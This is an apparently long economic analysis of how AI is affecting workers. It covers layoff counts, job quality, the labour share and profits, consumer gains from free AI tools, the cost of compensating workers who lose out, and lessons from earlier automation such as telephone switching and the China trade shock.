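The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is fewer than one in a thousand American jobs, but 21% of the 692,510 cuts announced in those months (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). In all of 2025, employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

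The monthly figures are erratic. Employers had blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts by the end of July, but they blamed it for only about 8,700 in August, September and October combined. In November they blamed it for 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure. AI's ability to replace workers can't have changed that much in a month, so the count probably depends on when a few large companies announce cuts.

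Some of the announcements also concern jobs that have not yet been cut. Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, says that consumer-products makers and insurers now cite AI, as technology companies do, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This is stronger evidence that more industries are planning around AI than that AI has already replaced their workers.

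Block, an American payments company, cut nearly half its staff in February 2026, and 中财网 lists it among the technology companies that have blamed AI for large layoffs. Whether AI caused the cut depends on how many people Block would have employed without AI. Block might have cut jobs anyway because it had hired too many people or wanted to raise profits, or it might have expected AI to take over work that people were still doing. It could have given the same reason in each case, so it would help to know which teams lost people, whether AI now does their work, and whether Block later hires replacements.

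Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. In an analysis, the think tank Brookings points out that executives face constant questions about how they will use AI to save money, and that blaming AI for layoffs is more flattering than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that claims that AI is replacing large numbers of workers don't match the data.

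Employers may also leave AI out of the reasons they give for layoffs. A company might fear a backlash from customers or want its remaining staff to cooperate with a new AI system. New York State bars its agencies from using AI to displace workers, so an agency that did so would have reason to give another explanation. A count of layoffs also misses jobs that disappear when an employer doesn't replace people who leave. If the British executives are right about how they will reduce employment, layoffs would make up at most a third of the reduction, so a count would miss the rest even if every employer reported its reasons honestly.

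The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill from US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require major companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (2026). The center, which opposes sweeping new regulation of AI, argues that the evidence doesn't yet support claims of dramatic job losses, but the lack of evidence is also a reason to collect more data, as the bill is meant to do.

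Compulsory reporting would cover companies that now say nothing about why they cut jobs. But each company would still have to judge what it would have done without AI, so two companies could make the same cut for the same reasons and report it differently. Researchers could check these judgments more easily if companies also reported their AI use, hiring and employment by occupation.

### How workers say their jobs have changed

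AI can make a job better or worse without eliminating it. There is less evidence on job quality than on employment, and much of it consists of workers' own assessments or expectations.

Jiang and colleagues (2025), cited by Brookings, found that greater AI exposure increased working hours and reduced employees' satisfaction. This suggests that workers don't necessarily keep the time AI saves them. Working conditions improved in one of the customer service experiments and worsened in another, so the effect on job quality probably depends on which tasks employers give to AI and what they ask workers to do with the time saved.

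In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. Someone might save an hour on a report but still have the same job and be given more reports to write.

Employers can also use software to monitor how people work. Andy Challenger told *Human Resources Director* that email and Slack messages can reveal whether staff feel less engaged after a company introduces AI, though he considers asking staff directly more reliable. At Amazon, workers started gaming an internal leaderboard that tracked AI use. These examples show that adopting AI can bring new forms of monitoring, but they don't show how many workers experience it.

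In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Those who handed more whole tasks to AI were just as likely as others to say they were learning. But people can't easily tell whether they are losing a skill while AI does the work. The consultants in the trial by Wiles and colleagues lost their advantage once they worked without ChatGPT.

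Users who delegated more were also more likely to expect AI to improve their autonomy, pay and job security over the next year. They may be right, or people who already like AI may delegate more. These are expectations, not measured changes in how much control users have over their work.

People fear job loss more for others than for themselves. Only 10% of the Claude users thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, slightly less than the usual rate of job loss in the United States. Of those, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of all respondents. But more than a third thought a junior colleague had over a 60% chance of losing their job. That is hard to reconcile with layoffs so far, although young people have had more trouble getting hired.

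Workers outside the technology industry may be more worried than Claude users. In *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports a survey of 1,005 American workers by Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable. Those who resisted earned about 20% less than those who embraced AI, but managers and other well-paid staff are probably more likely to adopt it, so the difference doesn't show that using AI raises pay.

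In Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 people, employees at organisations with AI were more likely than others to report disruption at work. They were also more likely to say their employer had cut staff, and more likely to say it had added staff. Neither result shows that AI caused the change, because growing companies may be quicker to adopt AI, and so may struggling ones that need to save money.

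## Who bears the costs and who receives the gains

AI can make a country richer while leaving its workers with less pay in total. Suppose a country produces $100 billion of output a year and workers receive 60% of it, or $60 billion. AI then raises output to $105 billion, but workers' share falls to 56%. Workers now receive $58.8 billion, which is 2% less, while owners of capital receive $46.2 billion, which is 15.5% more. Workers' total pay would have fallen unless their share stayed at about 57.1% or higher.

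### The labour share since ChatGPT

American workers' share of output is at a record low, but their pay is still rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in nonfarm businesses at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.1% and inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose by 1.0%. The labour share fell by 1.6% in that year, or about 0.9 percentage points, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). With the same output and an unchanged share, hourly pay would have risen by about 2.6% rather than 1.0%.

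Workers' share is lower on a broader measure. In the same quarter, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). On this measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The Bureau's figure is higher because it covers only nonfarm businesses and includes the labour of self-employed people.

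Most of the long decline in the labour share happened before ChatGPT. The share in the Bureau's series averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s, according to S&P Global (2026), and fell sharply in the 2000s. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, compares the latest fall with earlier ones. It finds that the latest fall followed the usual pattern after a recession and came from changes within industries, not from a shift towards industries that need fewer workers. This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because AI could lower the labour share within an industry. But the falls around the two previous recessions also came from within industries, long before employers had chatbots.

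Tariffs may explain much of the recent fall in the labour share. The economist Joel Prakken argues in *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) that the share has not fallen since ChatGPT's release if output excludes taxes on production and imports. Suppose a business sells goods for $100, of which workers receive $54, owners $38 and the government $8 in tariffs and sales taxes. If tariffs rise by $2 and the business raises its prices to cover them, the labour share falls from 54% to 52.9%, even though workers and owners receive the same amounts. Prakken's figures end in the first quarter of 2026, and the official share has since reached a new low. Still, his correction makes it hard to attribute more than a small part of the decline to AI.

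### Profits and share prices

After-tax corporate profits reached 12.2% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000, according to Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026). The industries that build and sell AI have done very well, but so have others.

| Industry | Change in profits from 2019 to the second quarter of 2026 |
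|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | +590% |
| Computers and electronics | +303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | +292% |
| Information | +270% |
| Retail | +111% |
| Food processing | +48% |
| For comparison: GDP, not adjusted for inflation | +54% |

AI can't account for the profits of oil producers and drug makers. Baker lists other reasons for the rising profit share, including less competition, weaker unions, stronger patents and lower corporate taxes. *I don't think there's a floor* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes record profit margins mainly to a decade of older automation, tighter cost control and capital spending. On this account, AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer firms.

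AI has probably raised the profits of chip designers and other suppliers to data centres, but those profits are poor evidence that employers have saved on wages. A chip designer records its profit when it sells the chips, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Total profits can therefore rise sharply during a building boom even if AI hasn't replaced any workers.

The wealth that AI has created for shareholders is even harder to measure. A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so a rise might reflect expected sales of new products, expected savings on wages or excessive optimism. Adding share gains to profits would also count some of the same money twice, because the price already includes expected profits.

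When share prices rise, people gain in proportion to the value of the shares they own. If AI raises share prices by 20%, a household with $1 million in shares gains $200,000, and a household with $5,000 of shares in a retirement account gains $1,000. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, told S&P Global that the rewards of growth were increasingly going to corporate profits and to high-income households that own shares.

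Who receives the gains from automation also affects workers who own nothing, because in the task model automation creates work elsewhere only if people spend what they gain from it. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses Federal Reserve estimates that spending rises by 0.8 cents per extra dollar among the fifth of households with the highest incomes and by 7.5 cents among other households. On those figures, $100 billion in gains would add $0.8 billion to spending if it all went to the top fifth and $7.5 billion if it all went to other households.

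### Workers who gain

Some of the money reaches people as wages. Roytburg reports that building data centres supports jobs in construction and manufacturing, and that a manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve his industry would otherwise be in recession. But much of the equipment comes from abroad. By the summer of 2026, US net imports of large computers were running at $450 billion a year, up from roughly $50 billion a year until 2023. A good part of American spending on AI therefore goes to workers and shareholders in other countries.

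Demand also seems to be moving towards technical staff. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 American executives, found that routine clerical roles were declining while relative demand for skilled technical roles was growing. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth.

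European firms that adopt AI pay more than others, according to *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers estimate that AI raises output per worker by 4%, mostly in medium and large firms, without reducing employment. As with Danish chatbot users, the higher pay may have come first, if firms that already paid well were quicker to adopt AI.

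### Free tools and lower prices

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so economic statistics barely record what they gain as consumers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this gain by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment. Each of the 1,908 people in the March 2026 sample received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would need $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the estimate had risen to $183 billion by July, from $116 billion a year earlier.

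The typical user gains far less than the average of $124.50. Half of users would give up AI for about $11 a month, or roughly $140 a year, while 12% refused even $500. Those who refused are counted at $500 each, so they account for about half of the average.

The true total could be higher, because some of these people might have refused $5,000. It could also be lower, because nobody had to give anything up, and people usually demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. Almost half of the sample used AI for work, and an employee might demand a large payment to go without AI while colleagues keep it, yet lose little if nobody had it. Adding up individual answers would then overstate the total loss if everyone went without AI.

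Blank, Schubert and Zhang use records of households' internet browsing instead of survey answers, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They conclude that use at home will probably make up a substantial share of AI's economic effect.

Free AI tools spread their benefits more evenly than company shares do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the value people place on AI is only weakly related to income and not significantly related to having a degree. Frequent users value it most, and men value it more than women do. But the estimate covers only users, and in late 2025 about 44% of American adults under 65 did not use generative AI.

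Collis calculated that consumers received about 93% of the welfare gains from generative AI in 2024, by comparing their benefit of $97 billion with about $7 billion of revenue for the companies that sell the tools. The calculation leaves out rising share prices, employers' savings and any pay that workers lose, so it does not show that ordinary people receive 93% of everything AI produces.

If laboratories stopped building better models, people could keep using the current ones. Consumers would lose only the improvements, so the $183 billion also doesn't measure the cost of a development slowdown. Recent improvements may have added little to users' gains. Nguyen reports that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, and that the total grew because more people used AI. But a few months of survey data aren't enough to establish this, and better models may have attracted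 some of the new users.

Consumers can also gain when AI makes other goods and services cheaper, but record profit margins suggest that American businesses have not passed on all their cost savings, whether from AI or other sources.

### Exposure and vulnerability

A 35-year-old programmer in a large city and a 59-year-old secretary in a small town may have jobs that are equally exposed to AI. If the programmer has a year's savings and several possible employers nearby, losing the job might be a setback, but the secretary might never earn as much again. Measures of exposure don't reflect this difference because they describe the tasks in a job and not the worker's circumstances.

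*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates how well workers in 356 occupations, covering almost 96% of the US workforce, could cope with losing their jobs. Its index of "adaptive capacity" is based on workers' savings, their age, the number of jobs available locally and how easily their skills transfer to other work. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, while 6.1 million, or about one in six, are in occupations with low capacity.

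Most of these 6.1 million workers do clerical and administrative work, and 86% are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's publication, reports from the same research that they are more common in smaller metropolitan areas, college towns, the Mountain West and parts of the Midwest. If the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues are right about clerical roles, AI is already reducing demand for their kind of work.

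Graduates often work in occupations that are highly exposed to AI, but workers in many of these occupations are also well able to adapt if they lose their jobs. An unemployed graduate may therefore be more likely to blame AI than a clerk without a degree, even though the clerk is at greater risk from it.

The index describes the average worker in each occupation, so the 26.5 million include many people with no savings or with skills that only one employer needs. It also leaves out people without jobs. The clearest sign of harm in the payroll records is that employers are hiring fewer workers in their early twenties, who count as adaptable because of their age but may have neither savings nor experience.

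Workers' capacity to adapt also depends on the pace of change. A bookkeeper's skills might transfer to payroll administration or insurance claims, but they help much less if AI takes over those jobs at the same time as bookkeeping.

### Countries that sell services

When an American company replaces foreign workers with AI, the losses and the gains can fall in different countries. India exports software and other business services, and the Philippines has many call centres that serve American customers. Suppose an American retailer pays a call centre in Manila $1 million a year, $600,000 of which goes on wages, and then replaces it with an AI service that costs $300,000 a year. The Philippines loses $1 million in annual exports, including the $600,000 in wages, and the lost jobs don't appear in American payroll records. The retailer saves $700,000 a year, and the AI supplier, probably also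 American, receives the other $300,000.

The US government could tax the retailer and the AI supplier to help American workers who lose their jobs. The Philippine government would have to support the call centre's former staff, but it can't easily tax either company. A country can therefore lose from AI even if the world as a whole gains enough to compensate everyone.

AI could also help these countries win more work. It has already made some customer support agents in the Philippines more productive. If AI helps programmers at an Indian software firm work faster, the firm could lower its prices and attract clients who previously couldn't afford custom software. These countries are more likely to lose work when AI can deal with customers directly, because clients may then not need a call centre.

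Unemployment figures may not show the harm to workers in poorer countries. People without savings or unemployment benefits often can't afford to wait for a suitable job, so they take informal work, such as street trading, with no contract or social insurance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) uses a model with formal and informal jobs to study whether cheaper AI could push workers in developing economies into such work.

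American restrictions would not necessarily protect foreign workers. A rule against replacing employees in the United States with AI would still let companies replace their contractors in Manila. Slowing the development of better models would delay the pressure on both groups, as long as developers elsewhere did not build such models instead.

### How much compensation would cost

Within one country, the people who gain from AI could compensate those who lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how high a tax this would require. Some workers in the model, such as translators and routine coders, compete with AI. Others, such as machine learning engineers and software architects, build AI and are also useful elsewhere in the economy. Everyone else, including nurses and teachers, neither competes with AI nor builds it.

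Workers who compete with AI can charge no more than it costs, because employers can use AI instead. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls and so does their pay. The builders' pay rises faster than the country's output, because AI companies and other employers both want to hire them. Nurses' and teachers' pay rises in line with output.

The simplest version leaves out nurses and teachers and has equal numbers of builders and competing workers. Suppose both groups matter equally in production, only the builders make AI, and each worker earns 100 just before firms start using it. Let A be AI's productivity relative to that starting point. In the model, competing workers then earn 100/√A and builders earn 100√A. To restore competing workers' pay to 100, the government must transfer a share (√A - 1)/A of the builders' pay to them.

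| AI productivity (A) | Competing worker's pay | Builder's pay | Transfer that restores competing worker's pay to 100 | Tax on builders for that transfer | Tax on builders if both groups share income equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 29 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 67 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 75 | 19% | 47% |
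| 49 | 14 | 700 | 86 | 12% | 49% |

The tax rate that fully compensates competing workers rises at first because AI that has only just become worth using adds little to output. When A is 1.1, a competing worker has lost 4.7 and a builder has gained 4.9, so the loss is almost as large as the gain. The rate later falls because a competing worker can never lose more than 100, while the builder's pay keeps growing. The transfer keeps rising, though. By the last row, 86% of a competing worker's income comes from the government, and a later government could take it away.

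Sharing all income equally requires a tax rate that keeps rising, because the pay gap keeps widening. Guaranteeing that workers won't lose from AI therefore costs a government much less than guaranteeing them an equal share of the gains.

In this model, allowing AI and compensating competing workers leaves them no worse off than stopping AI would, and leaves builders better off. When A is 4, a transfer leaves competing workers with 100 and builders with 150, while stopping AI at the start would have left each group with 100. Without a transfer, competing workers have only 50, so they have good reason to prefer a slowdown if they don't expect the government to compensate them.

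A monopoly in AI would have effects similar to an adoption slowdown. The monopolist keeps the price high, so firms use less AI and competing workers' pay falls less. Output also grows less. Jackson and Kanik show that every group of workers could do better if AI suppliers competed and the workers who lost out were compensated. In the early years, taxing the monopolist's profits would not raise enough to cover competing workers' losses. Under the assumptions used for the table, the profits cover those losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first used it.

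Retraining workers who compete with AI so that they can help build it raises the pay of those who succeed, but it doesn't narrow the pay gap. More builders make AI cheaper to produce, which lowers the pay of those who still compete with it. Those workers do better in the long run if AI companies also need them, perhaps to check what AI produces. In that case, their pay falls for a time, then rises with the country's economic output. If AI takes over that work too, their pay doesn't start rising again.

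The tax rates are not forecasts. The model assumes that everyone stays employed, that taxes don't discourage work and that the government knows which workers compete with AI. Apart from the monopolist's profits, all income in the model goes to workers, so it can't show what happens when owners of capital receive a growing share. Jackson and Kanik suggest that a government could also tax the owners of scarce resources used to make AI, such as computing equipment, energy and land.

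### Which workers a slowdown would help

Most workers also consume what AI produces, and some own shares. Suppose better AI would cut an office clerk's pay by 5%, lower all prices by 1% and make free AI tools worth $100 a year more to each user. A care worker's pay would stay the same.

| Effect of better AI per year | Clerk earning $45,000 | Care worker earning $35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | -$2,250 | $0 |
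| Savings from lower prices | +$430 | +$350 |
| Better free tools | +$100 | +$100 |
| Total | -$1,720 | +$450 |

The clerk gains as a consumer but loses much more as a worker. A slowdown that prevented all these changes would leave the clerk $1,720 a year better off and the care worker $450 a year worse off. If there were more than about four care workers for each clerk, the slowdown would leave the two groups worse off overall. Someone might still favour it because it would spare the clerk a loss of almost 4% of their pay, while the care worker would miss out on a gain of little more than 1%.

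Savings can offset some of the loss. If the clerk had $20,000 of retirement savings in shares and AI raised share prices by 10%, the one-off gain of $2,000 would cover the loss for a little over a year. That might be enough for a clerk close to retirement, but a younger clerk could face the lower pay for decades.

The type of slowdown also determines which workers lose out. Limiting AI in clerical work would protect clerks at the expense of people who buy the services they help provide. Limiting the construction of data centres would immediately take work away from builders and electricians, while clerks would benefit only if employers were waiting for better models before replacing them.

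## What happened to workers in earlier waves of change

Researchers have followed people for decades after machines or imports took over their work, which nobody can yet do for AI. Workers already in those jobs often earned less for many years, and some stopped working. People who started work later usually found other jobs, though not always equally good ones.

### What existing workers lost

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years, exchanges serving more than half of the national network switched to machines. Most towns made the change in a single step, but similar towns did so at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these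 differences in timing to measure what happened to the operators.

They followed women from one census to the next, using records from a genealogy website to find those who had married and changed their names. Ten years later, women who had been operators in towns that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in towns that hadn't. The difference isn't larger because many young women would have left the job anyway. Operators over 25 were more likely to have made a career of it, and the switch made them about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less.

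A government survey from the time found similar results. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 worked in other industries. The other 27 apparently had no job.

Computers took over routine office and factory work much more gradually, but the people who did that work still fell behind. *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) studied them using a long-running survey of American families. Using Cortes's data, *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that people who held routine jobs in 1985 were earning 16% less by 2007 than similar people who had started in other occupations. The gap reflects both lower pay and more time out of work. Pay in the routine jobs themselves fell by 22% to 30% relative to other occupations, so being able to change occupations spared these workers only part of the loss.

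Cortes reports in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* that men who stayed in routine jobs had slower wage growth than men who left, even those who left for less skilled manual work. The best-paid routine workers tended to move up into professional jobs and the worst-paid into manual ones. Because the leavers were not typical, their faster wage growth doesn't mean everyone who stayed would have gained by leaving.

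Imports can take away people's work much as machines do. In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used Social Security records to follow Americans who worked in manufacturing in 1991, before most of the surge in imports from China. They compared workers in industries where these imports later grew a lot with similar workers in industries where they grew little. American demand also affects imports, so the researchers based their estimates on the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries. Between 1992 and 2007, a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure to these imports earned less in total than one at the 25th percentile. The gap was 46% of a year's initial pay, or just under 3% a year over the 16 years.

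The loss was very uneven. Low earners tended to move from one factory job to another, where they again faced Chinese competition. High earners could change employers with little loss of pay, and those who did were more likely to leave manufacturing.

Swedish workers fared about as well on average. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, found that people whose occupations shrank lost no more than 2% to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013. But the lowest earners in each occupation lost considerably more, according to an earlier summary by Edin and colleagues. In both countries, the average loss is a poor guide to the losses of the people who could least afford them.

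### What happened to people who started work later

When a town's telephone exchange switched to machines, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, had recruited mainly young, white, American-born women, and operating had provided about 2% of that group's jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, because turnover was high, the switch may have deprived 10% to 15% of women in the worst-affected cohorts of a chance at an entry-level job.

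Yet employment among later cohorts of young women didn't fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and more worked in food service, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so employers seem to have created new tasks for the available workers. Towns adjusted less well if they depended on manufacturing or if the switch came during the Great Depression.

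Routine work in France also shrank mainly because fewer people entered it. *The Anatomy of Polarization* (Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues, 2026) used records covering about 1.9 million workers from 1984 to 2021. Before 1994, people entering and leaving employment added about 0.25 percentage points a year to routine jobs' share of employment. After that, they subtracted about 0.1 points a year, and most of the change was in clerical, administrative and supervisory work. Routine workers kept moving up into professional and technical jobs at the same rate. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that changes in young people's moves best explained the fall in American routine employment.

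Cerina and colleagues conclude that automation did not push existing French workers down the occupational ladder. This is more encouraging than the American evidence on pay, but both could be right. Cerina and colleagues count moves between types of job, so they would not count a clerk as worse off if she kept the same job for 20 years while her pay stagnated. Many newcomers also went into manual and service jobs, which pay about a third less than routine ones.

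In *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu find that the groups whose routine employment fell the most account for much of the rise in low-paid manual work and joblessness in the United States. They estimate that automation alone explains only a small part of these changes.

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs in Germany fully offset the factory jobs that industrial robots eliminated. Existing workers took on new tasks in the same plants and had more stable employment, while the burden of this change fell mostly on young people entering the labour market.

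Strong unions seem to have a similar effect in the United States. The economist Leon Huetsch argues that when dismissing people is costly, firms cut hiring instead, even before they install the machines. Where more of the exposed workers belonged to unions, young workers lost more relative to older ones, and total employment in those jobs fell faster.

So far, AI's effects look more like those of robots in Germany than those of telephone switching, since American employers have reduced hiring in jobs exposed to AI more than they have laid people off. Young people today can therefore take only limited reassurance from the success of the young women who would once have become operators.

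### Robots and early industrialisation

Studies that follow individuals can't show whether a technology reduces employment overall. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) instead compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. It found that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If 60% of adults work, that is about three jobs lost per robot. MIT Sloan put the total loss at about 400,000 jobs when the study appeared, well under 1% of American employment.

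Comparing firms could miss these losses. Firms that install robots often grow by taking business from competitors, so they may hire people while employment in the area falls. Even so, the German results show that robots don't always reduce total employment.

Early industrialisation in Britain raised output long before it raised wages much. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by about 12%. Wages then began to keep pace with output, but those 60 years were longer than most people's working lives. Allen attributes the delay largely to the new technology's need for capital, which raised profits until investment caught up. This resembles the race between automation and capital accumulation in Korinek and Suh's model. Allen's figures are national averages, so they don't distinguish displaced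 workers from everyone else.

In *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) takes a more optimistic view of the history of textile work. He cites the economist James Bessen's finding that weavers' and spinners' pay stagnated for three decades before 1860 and rose substantially over the next three. Higgins credits the rise to machines such as the power loom, which he says factories adopted from around 1860. But American mills had used power looms since the 1810s, so the wage figures are consistent with a long delay between a technology's arrival and higher pay for the workers who use it.

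Higgins also points out that American manufacturing lost 2.3 million jobs in the recession of 1981–82 and regained 1.5 million by 1984, while services added about 10 million jobs during the decade. Unemployment was slightly lower in 1989 than in 1979. These figures are good evidence that the economy as a whole recovered, but they don't show what happened to the people who had lost their jobs.

### Job loss, health and communities

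Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when plants cut staff in the early 1980s recession. Six years later, these workers were still earning 25% less a year than they otherwise would have. Individual workers could therefore suffer large losses despite the national recovery that Higgins describes.

Job loss can also shorten people's lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that displaced workers' risk of death roughly doubled in the short term and that their life expectancy fell by 1 to 1.5 years. Few people of working age die in any given year, so a doubling adds a small number of deaths, for example raising the annual toll from 4 to 8 per 1,000 workers.

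These estimates come from people who lost established jobs, so they are most relevant if AI leads to layoffs. Studies of displaced workers can't measure the harm to people who never get hired and may spend years without building a career.

Import competition affected whole communities. *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) reports that wages and labour-force participation in the most exposed areas stayed low, and unemployment stayed high, for at least a decade. People rarely moved away in response. When a large employer closes, local shops and restaurants lose customers, so people who never worked in a factory can lose income too. Workers in exposed industries also spent more time relying mainly on disability benefits, which suggests that some left the labour force for good.

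The damage may also have political effects. Chinese exports to the United States stopped surging after about 2010. *China trade shock* (2025) examines how communities and workers fared over the longer run, partly to see whether their experiences contributed to the rise of right-wing populism.

### Whether slower change did less harm

These cases differ in many ways besides speed, so none of them isolates its effect. The decline of routine work took decades and left workers 16% behind, so gradual change can still harm workers. Knowing how they adjusted helps in judging whether a faster decline would have hurt them more.

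Lehr and Restrepo estimate reallocation rates for three changes by finding the rates at which their model reproduces the losses that other researchers observed.

| Change | Pace | Affected workers who move to unaffected work each year | Time for half of them to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's tariff cuts | Mostly within two years from 1990 | 3% | 23 years |
| Routine work, United States | About two decades | 2.7% | 26 years |
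| Chinese imports, United States | About 16 years | 1.8% | 39 years |

Three estimates from one model aren't enough to establish whether the pace of change affects how quickly workers move to other work. But workers did not move noticeably faster when the change was gradual, and at these rates many would retire before finding unaffected work.

Slower change has a clear advantage because retirements can absorb more of the job losses. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, 20 of them retire each year, and employers need 200 fewer workers. If the jobs disappear within two years, 40 people retire and 160 others have to leave. If the jobs disappear over ten years, retirements cover all 200, provided that employers stop hiring. Young people then have to enter other occupations. If other jobs are available, they will lose less than a displaced 50-year-old would, because they have not spent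 decades acquiring skills that employers no longer want.

*The Structure of Occupational Mobility in France* (2024) describes research by Adão and colleagues, who found that where skills are specific to an occupation, labour markets adjust less through older workers changing occupations and more through young people gradually entering different work.

There is less evidence that existing workers benefit from time to retrain. Swedish workers in declining occupations spent more time in retraining but still lost income. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that workers recover only about 20% of their wage losses by changing occupation, partly because automation and AI also affect the jobs that need similar skills. Retraining could still matter more when many people need it at once. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models how rapid adoption could overload retraining and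 push people out of the labour force.

History supports the idea that speed matters, but mainly for changes that take decades. If 2% of workers retire each year, a two-year delay allows only about 4% of them to retire before the change arrives. Even a long delay does little if young people keep entering the occupation. The number of young telephone operators was still growing before towns switched to automatic dialing, so a later switch could have displaced just as many women as an earlier one. A slowdown would do more for workers if people knew which jobs were likely to shrink and could avoid training for them.

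### How AI could differ

AI could affect far more occupations at once than most earlier changes did. Automatic telephone switching eliminated one occupation, and Chinese imports directly disrupted the jobs of about 1.6% of American workers, by Lehr and Restrepo's estimate. Most other jobs remained open to the people affected. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could become secretaries, but AI may reduce demand for secretaries and customer service workers at the same time. The automation of routine work is a closer comparison, since the occupations involved employed more than a third of American workers in 1985. But machines took over only part of those jobs, over decades.

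AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies did. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain why AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching. Operators' work was connected to almost every other part of the business, and the machines were profitable only in larger markets until they improved. Employers face similar problems in fitting AI into existing work, but they can buy access to a model without building anything like a new exchange in every town, and the models improve within months.

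Feigenbaum and Gross think that telephone operators disappeared more abruptly than most occupations now at risk will. They also point out that AI is a broad category of technology that affects different kinds of work differently, whereas mechanical switching simply replaced people. These are good reasons not to expect every exposed occupation to collapse. But they published this comparison in early 2024, before AI agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person several days.

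Chinese imports are an imperfect comparison for AI because they took business away from American firms. When a furniture factory closed, its cleaners, drivers and managers could all lose their jobs, even if no machine could do their work. AI usually takes over some of a firm's tasks and can make the firm more competitive, so the rest of the staff may keep their jobs and the government can still tax the profits. Job losses from AI may also be less concentrated in particular towns, which would make it easier for displaced workers to find work nearby.

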